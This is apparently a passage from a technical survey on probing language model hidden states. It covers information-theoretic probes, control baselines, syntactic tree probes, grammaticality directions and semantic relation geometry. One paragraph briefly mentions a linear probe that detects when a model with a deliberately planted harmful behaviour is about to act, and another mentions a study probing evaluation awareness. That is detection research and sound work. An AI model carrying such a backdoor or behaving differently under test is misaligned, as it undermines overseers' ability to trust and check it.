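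Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, change the definition of information itself. Their starting point is an encrypted message, which has full mutual information with the plan it describes but is useless to a reader who cannot break the code. They choose a family V of allowed predictors and define

H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log f(y | x) that any f in V can reach

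I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

where H_V(Y) is the same minimum without access to X. If V contains every possible function, I_V is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller V, computation can create usable information, as decryption does.

In the earlier example, a noun is plural exactly when two numbers, a and b, have the same sign, a rule that a linear probe cannot capture. If a and b are each +1 or −1, and all four combinations are equally common, the mutual information between (a, b) and grammatical number is one bit, but the usable information for linear probes is zero. Once the next layer computes the product ab, the usable information rises to one bit, while the mutual information stays the same.

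Both measures depend on the researcher's choices: code length on the kind of probe and the number of examples, and usable information on the family of functions V. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) treats V as a hypothesis about the form in which a model stores a property. Linear functions are a reasonable first hypothesis, since each layer of a transformer begins by taking weighted sums of its input. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) limits the amount of data instead of the family of functions, and computation can also increase its measure.

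### Properties that come with other properties

Even a small probe that learns quickly from few examples may be detecting something other than the property it is meant to detect. In ordinary English, a word's identity is usually enough to predict its part of speech, so a part-of-speech probe would score well on vectors that encoded only word identity. Researchers account for this by running the same kind of probe on simpler inputs.

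One such input comes from an untrained network. Voita and Titov replaced the weights in ELMo's upper layers with random ones and kept the trained word vectors underneath. These are the accuracies of their probes:

| Property | Static input | Untrained layer 1 | Trained layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 91.3 | 95.7 | 97.8 |
| Dependency label | 80.9 | 90.3 | 94.0 |
| Type of phrase | 75.9 | 77.6 | 86.4 |
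| Semantic role (who did what to whom) | 81.1 | 84.4 | 91.9 |

For dependency labels, the trained layer gains 13.1 points over the static input, and a layer with random weights gains 9.4. The random layer still mixes in the vectors of neighbouring words, and the probe can learn to use the mixture. For phrase types, the trained layer gains 10.5 points and the random layer only 1.7, so training matters far more than it does for dependency labels. Code length separates trained from random networks more clearly. In all seven tasks that Voita and Titov tried, the random layer's gain in compression was less than half of the trained layer's.

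Both the model's static input vectors and independent static vectors such as fastText can serve as baselines, but subtracting a baseline's score can mislead. A layer might discard everything the word itself reveals about part of speech and keep only what the context adds, such as whether *love* is a noun in a given sentence. A probe on that layer would score below the static baseline, even though the layer contains the information that static vectors lack.

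Hewitt and colleagues avoid this by giving the baseline to both probes. One probe receives the static vector and the hidden state, and the other receives the static vector with zeros in place of the hidden state. The difference between the two probes' results measures what the hidden state adds. For part of speech in ELMo, plain subtraction gives 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second. Conditional probing narrows the gap, giving 0.22 and 0.20. In RoBERTa, a twelve-layer relative of BERT, conditional probing shows that the part-of-speech information that depends on context persists much deeper than part-of-speech information as a whole appears to. What fades in the later layers is mostly information the input already provided. This largely confirms the suspicion about word identity that Hewitt and Liang raised two years earlier.

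Baselines of this kind can also undermine claims about richer properties than grammar, as a later section on facts about the world describes.

### Predicting the vector from the property

A probe's score does not indicate how much of a vector is about the property. In wav2vec2, a transformer trained on speech, one linear probe identifies the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and another identifies the speech sound with 70.3%. The two tasks have different numbers of labels and different difficulty, so the scores can't be compared. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, therefore run the prediction backwards. Their encoding probe takes a list of features and reconstructs the hidden state, using linear regression with a penalty on large weights. The measure of failure is the unexplained variance:

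UV = (sum of squared errors) / (total variation of the hidden states around their mean)

To measure what a group of features contributes beyond the others, the researchers fit the regression with all features, then refit it without that group and measured the rise in unexplained variance (UV). For BERT, they used about 180,000 word pieces from audiobook transcripts. The syntactic features were part of speech, dependency label, sentence length, and the word's position and depth in the parse tree. FastText vectors represented the words themselves.

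Removing either group raised the unexplained variance in both BERT and the speech models, and removing the word vectors raised it more. Shen and colleagues conclude that the syntactic information in hidden states is not just a by-product of word identity. But their control for word identity is weak. A linear classifier on their fastText vectors gets the part of speech right only 62.8% of the time, while Voita and Titov's probe got 91.3% from ELMo's static input. So the part-of-speech feature can add information about the word itself that a linear regression fails to get from fastText. Giving the regression a separate indicator for every word would be a stricter test.

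The ranking of word vectors above syntax is also uncertain, because the number of features in a group affects how much it can explain. When Shen and colleagues compressed the word vectors from 100 numbers to 25 in a test on wav2vec2, the vectors' contribution fell to about 57% of its original size. With 10 numbers, it fell to about 29%. Comparing the same group of features across models is safer than ranking different groups against each other.

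A probe can decode a property that accounts for a negligible share of the vector. The clearest example is a version of wav2vec2 fine-tuned to identify speakers. A probe can still decode speech sounds from its top layers at better than the baseline rate. But removing the phonetic features barely affects how well the remaining features reconstruct those layers' vectors, while removing the speaker's identity leaves almost none of the variance explained.

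A distinction can also explain most of the variance in a representation without affecting the model's output. In the two-number model from the first section, suppose that b marked animals instead of plurals and took the values +10 and −10. The distinction between animals and other things would then explain 99% of the variance, even though the output step multiplies b by zero.

### What each method rules out

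| Method | Rules out | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Control task | Treating a flexible probe's high score as strong evidence | Whether the probe really memorised the labels |
| Description length | A high score that takes a large probe or a lot of data | Whether the easy pattern is the property or a correlate |
| Usable information | The objection that all lossless vectors are equal | Which family of probes to allow |
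| Untrained network | A score due to the architecture and the word vectors alone | What exactly training added |
| Static vectors, with conditional probing | A score due to the word alone | Correlates that depend on context |
| Encoding probe | A contribution that the other listed features explain | Features missing from the list |

Belinkov describes limits that nothing in the table removes. Researchers can probe only for properties they thought of in advance, and mostly for those that already have labelled data, which is often in English. A result applies to one trained model and one set of examples, though researchers tend to generalise it to an architecture or a language. A probe's success also doesn't show whether the model uses the information, which a later section discusses. Belinkov concludes that relative claims, such as that a property is easier to extract from one layer than from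 another, are better supported than absolute claims about the quality of a representation.

### Safeguards in recent studies

The debate over control tasks and information took place mainly between 2019 and 2022, on models that are now outdated, but its safeguards are still used. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies the original control task, which assigns each word a random tag. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the task to a different confound. Its probes predict which hidden states from a model's written-out reasoning will work when copied into another run. Early states work more often than late ones, so a probe could succeed by detecting position alone. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position.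 All 50 probes at the layers the paper focuses on did better than the second control.

Many studies also shuffle the labels of individual examples. This is a weaker test than Hewitt and Liang's. With shuffled labels no probe can beat chance on new examples, however much it memorises, so a score near chance mainly confirms that the evaluation is sound. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) illustrates the difference between baselines with a probe that picks one of ten emotions from a written description:

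| Input to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Hidden states, shuffled labels | 10.6% |
| Input embeddings | 54.5% |
| Word counts | 54.6% |
| Hidden states, layer 11 | 63.6% |

How much information about emotion the probe seems to have found in the hidden states depends on the baseline. It scores 53 points above the shuffled-label baseline, but only 9 points above a classifier that just counts words. For similar reasons, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compares its probes for unsafe prompts with classifiers that use only words, short strings of characters or prompt length. *Excess Separability* (2026) requires comparisons with both random labels and the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences between the two sets of items.

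*Represented but misread* (2026), which probes for information about a text's authorship, combines several of these checks. It compares the probe with classifiers based on words, characters, averaged input embeddings, and 14 surface statistics such as sentence length. It also holds out whole groups of texts from the same source, so that a probe can't succeed by recognising the source.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports a less informative check. It replaces the probe's direction with random ones and finds that they don't separate test prompts from ordinary ones. This shows that the trained direction separates them better than a random one would, but a direction that tracked topic or length would pass the same check.

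*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists six standards for probing: control tasks, the simplest adequate probe, causal tests, results across layers, a clear distinction between encoding and use, and stable results across random seeds and data splits. The list doesn't include a comparison with a classifier that sees only the text, although that baseline removed most of the apparent success in the emotion study.

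How much evidence a study needs depends on its claim. Barez and colleagues describe a linear probe that detects when a model with a deliberately planted harmful behaviour is about to show it. Given one triggered and one ordinary input, the probe scores the triggered one higher over 99% of the time. A probe used as an alarm only needs to detect something correlated with the behaviour, as long as the correlation holds on new inputs.

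## Syntactic structure

Words of the same grammatical class share neighbours even when their meanings are unrelated. For example, *theory* and *cabinet* both follow *the* and *a*, and often come before *of*. Verbs follow *to* and *will* instead. Simple counts of neighbouring words therefore contain some information about syntax.

### Word classes from neighbours

In the 1990s, Nick Chater, Steven Finch and Martin Redington studied how much grammatical information counts of nearby words contain (described in Contreras Kallens and Christiansen, 2024, *Distributional Semantics*). One of their studies used 2.1 million words of speech to children. For each of the 1,000 most frequent words, the researchers counted how often each of the 150 most frequent words appeared one word before it, two words before it, one word after it and two words after it, which gave each word a vector of 600 numbers.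 When they grouped words with similar vectors, the groups resembled nouns, verbs and other classes. The method worked better for content words than for function words such as *the*. Some groups also reflected meaning, such as a cluster of food words that included *playdough*, which small children often eat.

Window size affects whether the vectors reflect grammar or topic. The word just before a noun is often an article or an adjective, whatever the noun means. In a fifty-word window, nearly every word has *the* nearby, so *the* no longer distinguishes nouns from verbs, and most of the remaining differences come from topic. Narrow windows should therefore favour grammatical similarity.

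This part of syntax fits the derivations in earlier sections well, because words of one class have similar rows in the co-occurrence table.

But word classes don't determine how a particular sentence fits together. In *The prints of every vase aggravate Nina*, the verb is plural because of *prints*, even though the singular *vase* is next to it. Linguists describe such relations with a dependency tree, which attaches every word except the root to another word, called its head. Here the root is *aggravate*. *Prints* attaches to it as its subject and *Nina* as its object, *the* and *vase* attach to *prints*, and *of* and *every* attach to *vase*. A two-word window misses the link between *prints* and *aggravate*. A wider window pairs them, but it also pairs *vase* with *aggravate*.

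### Training on shuffled sentences

Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, tested how much a model's success depends on word order. They trained RoBERTa on books and Wikipedia articles after shuffling the words within every sentence. Shuffling breaks up phrases but preserves which words occur in the same sentence. For comparison, they trained a model on words drawn at random from the whole corpus, which preserves little more than how common each word is, and another on natural text without any information about word positions. They then trained each model further on ordinary sentences for several tasks. These are some of the accuracies:

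| First stage of training | Does the text answer the question? | Does one sentence imply the other? | Do the two sentences mean the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural text | 92.5% | 86.1% | 94.5% |
| Shuffled sentences | 89.1% | 82.6% | 89.7% |
| Random words from the corpus | 66.9% | 71.9% | 58.6% |
| Natural text without positions | 77.6% | 63.4% | 57.2% |

Shuffling the words lowered accuracy by an average of 3.3 points across all the tasks scored by accuracy, and removing co-occurrence as well lowered it by 18. Sinha and colleagues conclude that co-occurrence explains much of what the first stage of training contributes. In some cases, the models trained on shuffled text also did almost as well as the ordinary one on probes for syntax, which casts doubt on those probes. Shuffling did make the models worse at syntax when the researchers tested it through the models' own predictions, without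 a trained probe.

*Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues, 2022) points out, however, that the shuffled text still contained traces of the original order. Sinha and colleagues shuffled whole words before splitting them into tokens, so the pieces of a longer word stayed together in the right order. In short sentences, neighbouring words often end up side by side again by chance. Sentence length also gives a clue, because some words, such as *thank*, are typical of short sentences. Ravishankar and colleagues trained small models to separate these effects. Shuffling tokens instead of words left less information about order in the vectors that represent positions, and drawing every token at random from the whole corpus removed that information.

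They also trained a linear probe to tell which of two words comes first in an ordinary sentence. It was right 72% of the time with the shuffled model, 80% with the ordinary one and 50% with the one that had no positions. The shuffled and ordinary models receive each word's position as part of their input, so the probe's success shows only that the shuffled model preserves this input, which it could do without having learned anything about English word order.

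Shuffling lowers scores more on some tasks than on others. Ravishankar and colleagues found that scores fell by an average of 1.75 points on two further tasks, but by 8.1 points on a group of tasks that depend more on context. One of these tasks is to identify who *he* refers to in sentences like *Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him*, which requires knowing who explained the theory to whom.

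In many sentences, word order adds little information because the words themselves suggest it. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) describes using a language model to find the most likely order for a jumbled set of words. Jumbling the input lowered scores on nearly all tasks, but reordering the words this way removed most or all of the loss. High scores after shuffling are therefore better evidence about the tasks than about whether an ordinary model represents syntactic structure.

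### From distances to a tree

John Hewitt and Christopher Manning proposed a more direct test in 2019. Their structural probe looks for a linear map B under which squared distances between hidden states match distances in the dependency tree:

‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² ≈ d_ij

Here d_ij is the number of links on the path between words i and j. Training adjusts B to minimise the average absolute difference between the two sides, over all pairs of words in sentences with known trees. The same B has to work for every sentence. For the example sentence, the target distances are:

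| | The | prints | of | every | vase | aggravate | Nina |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| prints | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| of | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| every | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| vase | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| aggravate | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Nina | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

An algorithm turns the distances back into a tree by linking the closest pair of words, then the next closest, and so on, skipping any pair that already has a path between them. A seven-word sentence needs six links, and if the distances are exact, these join the six pairs at distance 1.

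A real probe's distances are approximate. Suppose it puts *prints* and *aggravate* at 1.3, *vase* and *aggravate* at 1.6, and the five other linked pairs at about 1. The five shortest links form two groups, one with *aggravate* and *Nina* and one with all the other words. The link between *prints* and *aggravate* then correctly joins the two groups. If 1.3 and 1.6 were swapped, *aggravate* would attach to *vase* instead, and five of the tree's six links would be right. Researchers report the share of correct links, here 83%, as the attachment score.

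Squared distances can reproduce trees that ordinary distances can't. For example, *prints*, *of* and *every* are each one link from *vase* and two links from one another. With ordinary distances, two points that are each 1 away from a centre and 2 away from each other must lie on opposite sides of it, and a third point can't be opposite both. With squared distances, the three words can each lie 1 away from *vase* in perpendicular directions, which makes the squared distance between any two of them 1 + 1 = 2. Any tree fits exactly if each of its links has its own direction, perpendicular to all the others.

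This proves that a suitable arrangement exists, but not that training should produce it. The theory of static word vectors doesn't predict that either, because it assigns each word a single vector, while a word's place in the syntax tree can change from sentence to sentence.

Distances also don't show which of two linked words is the head or how they are related. The 2024 polar probe identifies both by using the direction of the step between two words as well as its length. If steps between subjects and their verbs point in roughly one direction, and steps between objects and their verbs in another, the probe can label *prints* as the subject and *Nina* as the object. Reversing a step reverses its direction, which distinguishes the head from the word that depends on it.

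### Which links the probes miss

In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025), Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, who had also developed the polar probe, examined where both probes fail. They trained the probes on 11,827 web sentences, using the sixteenth layer of Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and BERT-large, and tested them on other web sentences and 80,000 artificial ones.

Both probes missed more links when the two words were further apart and when the link was deeper in the tree. In sentences like *The mouse quickly and silently moves*, putting three words between subject and verb lowered accuracy by about 40 percentage points. The polar probe's accuracy fell more slowly with distance than the structural probe's. The predictability of the words had little effect on accuracy, which is evidence against the idea that the probes only detect words that often occur together.

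In other studies, changing the words has disrupted probes more. Rowan Hall Maudslay and Ryan Cotterell reported in 2021 that probes don't generalise well to sentences made of nonsense words. La Malfa, Wicker and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Emergent Linguistic Structures in Neural Networks are Fragile*, replaced words with others of the same part of speech and found that the syntax they could recover from BERT and RoBERTa was brittle. Static vectors were equally brittle, and in some cases competitive with BERT.

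To see what the trained map B contributes, Diego-Simón and colleagues also built trees from distances between the raw hidden states. Overall, the probes were far more accurate than this baseline and another that used only the distance between words in the sentence. They had no advantage in structures ten levels deep. They also had none for the innermost subject and verb in sentences like *The cat that the fox chases moves*, probably because those two words are adjacent.

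The probes were especially poor at sentences like *The mouse by the cat moves*. They often linked the verb to both nouns, and produced more wrong trees than right ones. Errors were more common when the nearer noun had the same number as the subject, and so also agreed with the verb. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that the probe learns to favour neighbours because most links in the training sentences join adjacent words. They also suggest that the model might store the tree in a curved form that a linear map distorts, or might not represent it fully. Only the last of these causes would be a limitation of the language model.

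### Probe scores and grammatical choices

If models use such trees to choose between *aggravate* and *aggravates*, one might expect models with more accurate trees to choose correctly more often. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 32 open models with 14 million to 8 billion weights. It measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 test suites with 1,000 minimal pairs each. A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one respect, only one of which is acceptable. A model gets a pair right if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability.

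The researchers trained three syntactic probes on newspaper sentences: the structural probe, a probe whose map was restricted to a rotation followed by scaling along each axis, and a probe that predicted each word's head. To reduce the influence of the words themselves, they subtracted each word's static input vector from its hidden state.

Better models might have both higher probe scores and better grammar for reasons unrelated to trees. As a control, Agarwal and colleagues trained a fourth probe to predict the distance between the GloVe vectors of two words with the same part of speech, which requires no syntax. They then fitted a straight line to each probe's scores and the BLiMP accuracies of the 32 models:

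| Probe | Slope | p-value | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Structural, rotation and scaling only | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |
| Control, structural probe's layers | 0.127 | 0.165 | 0.032 |
| Control, head-word probe's layers | 0.043 | 0.031 | 0.117 |

The adjusted R² estimates how much of the variation in accuracy the probe's score explains. Only the control had a statistically significant link with accuracy; none of the three syntactic probes did.

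Only one of BLiMP's 13 grammatical phenomena, the choice between words like *themselves* and *herself*, had a significant link with a syntactic probe. The two structural probes had adjusted R² values of 0.27 and 0.36 for this phenomenon. But the control probe predicted accuracy on irregular word forms about as well, at 0.30, so an isolated correlation of this size is weak evidence that syntax is responsible. For subject-verb agreement, where a syntax tree should help most, all three slopes were slightly negative and far from significant.

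Agarwal and colleagues also identified the critical edge in each sentence of four difficult suites. This is the link that should decide the choice, such as the one between *prints* and *aggravate*. In three of the four suites, for most models, the probe and the model were both right or both wrong on only about 40% to 60% of the pairs. Attachment scores for whole trees were no more informative. Only 8 of the 67 suites had significantly higher scores for the pairs a model got right than for those it got wrong in at least five models.

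### One model and thirty-two

With 32 models, a real relationship could easily go undetected. The structural probe's result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.07 to 0.57. Detecting a true correlation of 0.28 80% of the time would take almost 100 models. The 32 models also include several sizes from the same families, such as GPT-2 and Pythia, so they provide less evidence than 32 independent models would.

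Even a true correlation of zero would reveal little about any single model. Suppose every model uses an accurate tree to choose its verbs, but the trees differ in how easily a linear probe can read them. Suppose also that the models lose points on BLiMP for other reasons, such as unfamiliar words. Probe scores and accuracy would then be unrelated across models, even though removing the tree would ruin each model's performance. The comparison is still evidence against the common practical assumption that a model with a higher probe score has better grammar.

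Comparisons of sentences within one model are more relevant to whether that model uses its tree, but the agreement of 40% to 60% is hard to interpret without knowing how much agreement to expect by chance. If a probe finds the critical edge in 90% of sentences and the model makes the right choice in 40%, they will agree 42% of the time even if their errors are unrelated. If either is right exactly half the time, chance agreement is 50%. The reported range is therefore about what we would expect if the probe's success on a sentence were nearly unrelated to the model's.

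The probe could still be at fault. One of the four suites uses sentences like *The prints of every vase aggravate Nina*, which have a noun between the subject and the verb. Diego-Simón and colleagues found that structural probes often make errors on such sentences. A model might therefore represent the link between *prints* and *aggravate* and use it to choose the verb, even though the probe attaches the verb to *vase*. Changing the represented tree during the model's computation would be a better test, and a later section covers such interventions.

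### A review of 337 articles

These studies are a small part of the research on syntax. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 articles that appeared up to July 2025. Of 147 studies that used probes, 85% reported recovering syntactic information, most often from the middle layers.

That percentage counts reports of success, regardless of the size of the effects or the controls used. Positive findings are also easier to publish, as Graichen and colleagues acknowledge. Most of the studies can't show whether models use the information, because 81% of the work only observed models without intervening in them. The evidence is also narrow, with 69% of the articles covering only English and 58% of the results coming from BERT and its variants.

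Behavioural tests show differences that probes miss. On BLiMP, the models' median accuracy was above 85% for every kind of agreement, but below 75% for several phenomena where syntax and meaning interact, such as which noun a pronoun can refer to and where words like *ever* can appear. Probing studies reported similar success rates for all these phenomena. If probe success indicated how well a model handles a phenomenon, the two sets of results should follow the same pattern. Graichen and colleagues argue that this mismatch supports Agarwal and colleagues' conclusion.

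Behaviour also varies by language. Across 113 languages, each step up a scale of available digital resources was associated with a gain of about 7 percentage points in accuracy. A result for English may therefore not hold for a language with less training text.

### A direction for grammaticality

Other probes test whether a sentence is grammatical without recovering its structure. A sentence's probability is an unreliable guide to whether it is grammatical, because people are more likely to write *The key to the cabinets are on the table*, which contains a common mistake, than a grammatical sentence with a complicated and unusual meaning.

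*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* trained probes on 50,000 ordinary sentences and copies damaged by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. Across six models, the probes scored the acceptable sentence in a BLiMP pair higher than the unacceptable one 80% to 88% of the time, compared with 75% to 80% for the models' own probabilities. The probes' advantage was largest for words like *ever*, where they were right 80% to 91% of the time and the probabilities were right 67% to 72% of the time. The probabilities did better on choices like *themselves* versus *herself*.

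Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, used an even simpler probe on 25 models. They averaged the hidden states of grammatical sentences and of ungrammatical ones, and took the difference between the two averages:

θ = μ_grammatical − μ_ungrammatical

The researchers centred the hidden states, and the probe then classified a sentence as grammatical if θ · h was positive. As a check, they applied the method to the word just before the error, where both sentences of a pair could still turn out to be grammatical, and found nothing beyond noise.

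To test whether the direction is general, Li and Kim computed it from one BLiMP suite and applied it to others, for all combinations of 40 suites. They counted a combination as successful if it beat a probe trained on shuffled labels by a statistically significant margin of at least five points. At the end of the sentence, 94% of combinations succeeded in Llama 3.1 8B but only 8% in the smallest Pythia model, which has 14 million weights. Leaving out combinations in which both suites tested the same phenomenon lowered the success rate by only about 2 points on average. So in larger models, a direction learned from one kind of error usually helps detect others. The signal is modest, though. In the five models with the strongest results, successful probes averaged about 67% accuracy in English, compared with 50% for guessing.

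The direction also carries over to other languages, though better in some models than in others. In the Llama models, English directions worked almost as well on French, German, Hebrew, Russian and Mandarin as directions from those languages, but they did much worse in OLMo 7B and Qwen3 4B. In six other languages, the probes trained on damaged English sentences also generally separated acceptable from unacceptable sentences better than probability did. Probes trained on other languages transferred less well.

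Several results suggest that the direction isn't just a measure of probability. Li and Kim computed it from improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. This should have reversed the direction if it tracked probability, but accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model. In the other study, probe scores correlated only weakly to moderately with probability (0.09 to 0.47). The same hidden states do contain information about probability, since a linear regression on the last token's state explained 51% to 68% of the variation in sentence probability.

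Plausibility doesn't account for the direction either. The direction's accuracy hardly changed when Li and Kim removed what it shared with directions for other properties, such as plausibility and truth. But it could no longer detect errors after they removed what it shared with the average of 26 directions from other grammatical tests.

Li and Kim's test does not rule out a direction that responds to very unexpected words, which can occur even in a sentence with high overall probability. Such a direction would pass the test because their probable ungrammatical sentences still contain an error. The results on plausibility are evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, since an implausible word is also unexpected. A stricter test would compare errors with grammatical words that are equally improbable at the same point in the sentence.

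Nobody has shown why next-token training produces this direction. Li and Kim mention a proposal by Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues that keeping track of truth helps prediction because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. Ungrammatical sentences might cluster in the same way, for instance in hastily written forum posts. Researchers could check this in the training data of Pythia and OLMo, which are public. If errors do cluster, researchers could spread the errors evenly through the text, retrain the model and see whether the direction still appears.

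## Relations between word meanings

*Cat* and *dog* are similar because they name the same kind of thing. *Dog* and *leash* name very different things but are associated, since one tends to bring the other to mind. *Dog* and *animal* are logically related because every dog is an animal. Linguists call *animal* a hypernym of *dog*, and *dog* a hyponym of *animal*.

Co-occurrence counts measure association directly, because associated words such as *dog* and *leash* often appear in the same window. Similar words share neighbours, as *cat* and *dog* share *fur*, *vet* and *feed*. Inclusion, the logical relation between *dog* and *animal*, is harder to detect. These two words also share many neighbours, so a high cosine can't distinguish inclusion from similarity. Their co-occurrence count can't show which word includes the other, because it is the same in both directions.

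### Opposites

Antonyms are even more difficult because they can occur in the same contexts. *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) gives the example of "the water is hot" and "the water is cold", where the adjectives have opposite meanings but identical neighbouring words. *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) notes that the cosine similarity between antonyms can be as high as that between true synonyms.

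The attribute model from the section on analogies helps explain why antonyms can have cosines as high as those of synonyms. Suppose the strengths of all attributes add up to 1, and *hot* and *cold* differ in a single attribute with a strength of 0.05. Their cosine is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. If *hot* and a synonym differ only in formality, which also has a strength of 0.05, their cosine is 0.90 too. The vectors contain the difference between *hot* and *cold*, but the cosine doesn't show which attribute differs.

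Counter-fitting, a 2016 method, adjusts trained word vectors to move synonyms closer together and antonyms farther apart. It needs lists of both, so the distinction comes from a dictionary rather than the training text.

### Probes for four relations

Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, tested whether hidden states contain more than cosines reveal. They took 1,000 word pairs for each of four relations from WordNet, plus 1,000 unrelated pairs, and put them into neutral sentences such as "The word A relates to B". They averaged the hidden states of each sentence and trained a linear probe to choose among the five classes. No word appeared in both the training and the test pairs. These are the accuracies at the best layer, where guessing would give 20%:

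| Relation | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms (*happy*, *joyful*) | 49% | 54% | 74% |
| Antonyms (*happy*, *sad*) | 68% | 73% | 98% |
| Hypernyms (*dog*, *animal*) | 54% | 56% | 75% |
| Hyponyms (*dog*, *beagle*) | 58% | 64% | 84% |
| Unrelated (*dog*, *table*) | 55% | 68% | 93% |

Diera and Scherp conclude that antonyms are the easiest relation and synonyms the hardest in all three models. The claim about synonyms is doubtful for Llama, where hypernyms have the lowest average over all layers (66%, against 72% for synonyms). Information about the relations was spread across the middle layers, with no sharp peak.

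When the researchers compared words without the surrounding sentence, however, the cosines in the middle layers were nearly the same for synonyms, antonyms and unrelated words. A large component common to all hidden states would have this effect, and subtracting the average state would remove that component.

Antonyms are surprisingly the easiest relation for the probe, possibly because many English antonyms differ by a prefix, as *happy* and *unhappy* do. A probe could learn to detect the prefix even in new words. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) also found that the identity of the two words signals antonymy more than other relations. Testing a classifier given only the words' spelling would show how much of the 98% requires a language model.

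The same paper found no characteristic geometry for synonyms and treats this as evidence against the distributional hypothesis. But the hypothesis predicts only that synonyms lie close together. A common direction for synonymy would also be odd, since the direction from *happy* to *joyful* is the opposite of the direction from *joyful* to *happy*.

### The two directions of a hierarchy

Hypernymy and hyponymy are inverse relations, so swapping the words in a pair should turn one into the other. Diera and Scherp swapped the words, switched the labels and retested the probe. In Llama, accuracy fell from 88% to 81% for pairs that began as hypernyms, and from 89% to 65% for pairs that began as hyponyms. The smaller models had similar drops. Diera and Scherp conclude that models represent hypernymy more robustly than hyponymy.

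The figures also support the opposite reading. After the swap, the original hyponym pairs become hypernym pairs, and vice versa. The probe correctly labelled only 65% of the new hypernym pairs, but 81% of the new hyponym pairs. The paper also uses the labels inconsistently, calling *dog* followed by *animal* hypernymy in one example and hyponymy in another.

A second experiment used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction is called a feature. For each relation, Diera and Scherp selected the features with the largest weights in a probe, 256 of 32,768 in Llama. They added these features to unrelated pairs, or removed them from pairs that had the relation:

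| Relation in Llama 3.1 8B | Gain in pairs classified as the relation after adding | Pairs no longer classified as the relation after removing |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 66 points | 24% |
| Antonyms | 79 points | 62% |
| Hypernyms | 69 points | 35% |
| Hyponyms | 75 points | 41% |

Random features had less than a tenth of the effect. The gains were at most 9 points in GPT-2 and 25 in Pythia. Removing features also reduced the probe's preference for the right relation about five times as much for hyponyms as for hypernyms. Diera and Scherp infer that Llama represents hypernymy with many redundant features and hyponymy with only a few.

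However, the researchers acknowledge that these percentages describe the probe's answers rather than the model's next word. They chose the features for their weight in the probe, so changing those features would be expected to alter its answers. The asymmetry may be a property of the probe rather than of Llama.

### Hierarchies as right angles

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, propose a layout for whole hierarchies of concepts. They subtract the average from the model's output vectors, then rescale the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction across the vocabulary, which is called whitening. g(t) denotes the resulting vector for token t.

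Suppose that a vector ℓ_animal represents being an animal and nothing else. Adding it to the last hidden state should make all animal words more likely without changing the odds of *dog* against *robin*. By the prediction formula, the log odds change by ℓ_animal · (g(dog) − g(robin)), so this product must be zero. All animal words then have the same dot product with ℓ_animal, and Park and colleagues choose the vector's length so that this product equals ‖ℓ_animal‖². Their orthogonality claim is that

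ℓ_animal · (ℓ_bird − ℓ_animal) = 0

The claim is easiest to check when each concept's vector is the average of its words' vectors. Then ℓ_animal · ℓ_bird is the average of ℓ_animal · g(t) over all words t for birds. Birds are animals, so this average is ‖ℓ_animal‖², which means the vector for *bird* is the vector for *animal* plus a vector perpendicular to it. The vectors for sibling concepts such as *bird*, *mammal* and *fish* form the corners of a triangle that is also perpendicular to ℓ_animal.

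Park and colleagues estimated vectors for 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts from WordNet. In Gemma 2B, the cosines between parents and refinements were close to zero, and the results were similar in Llama 3 8B.

The LessWrong post *intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* objects that this geometry appears almost everywhere. It reports the same right angles and polygons for categories of random objects, and even for output vectors from an untrained model. Whitening makes most vectors nearly perpendicular, which is enough to produce the pattern. Suppose three perpendicular vectors of length 1 represent the tokens in a category. Their average has a squared length of 1/3, and its dot product with each token is also 1/3, so the difference between any token and the average is perpendicular to the average. Each token therefore counts as a perfect subcategory, whatever it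 means.

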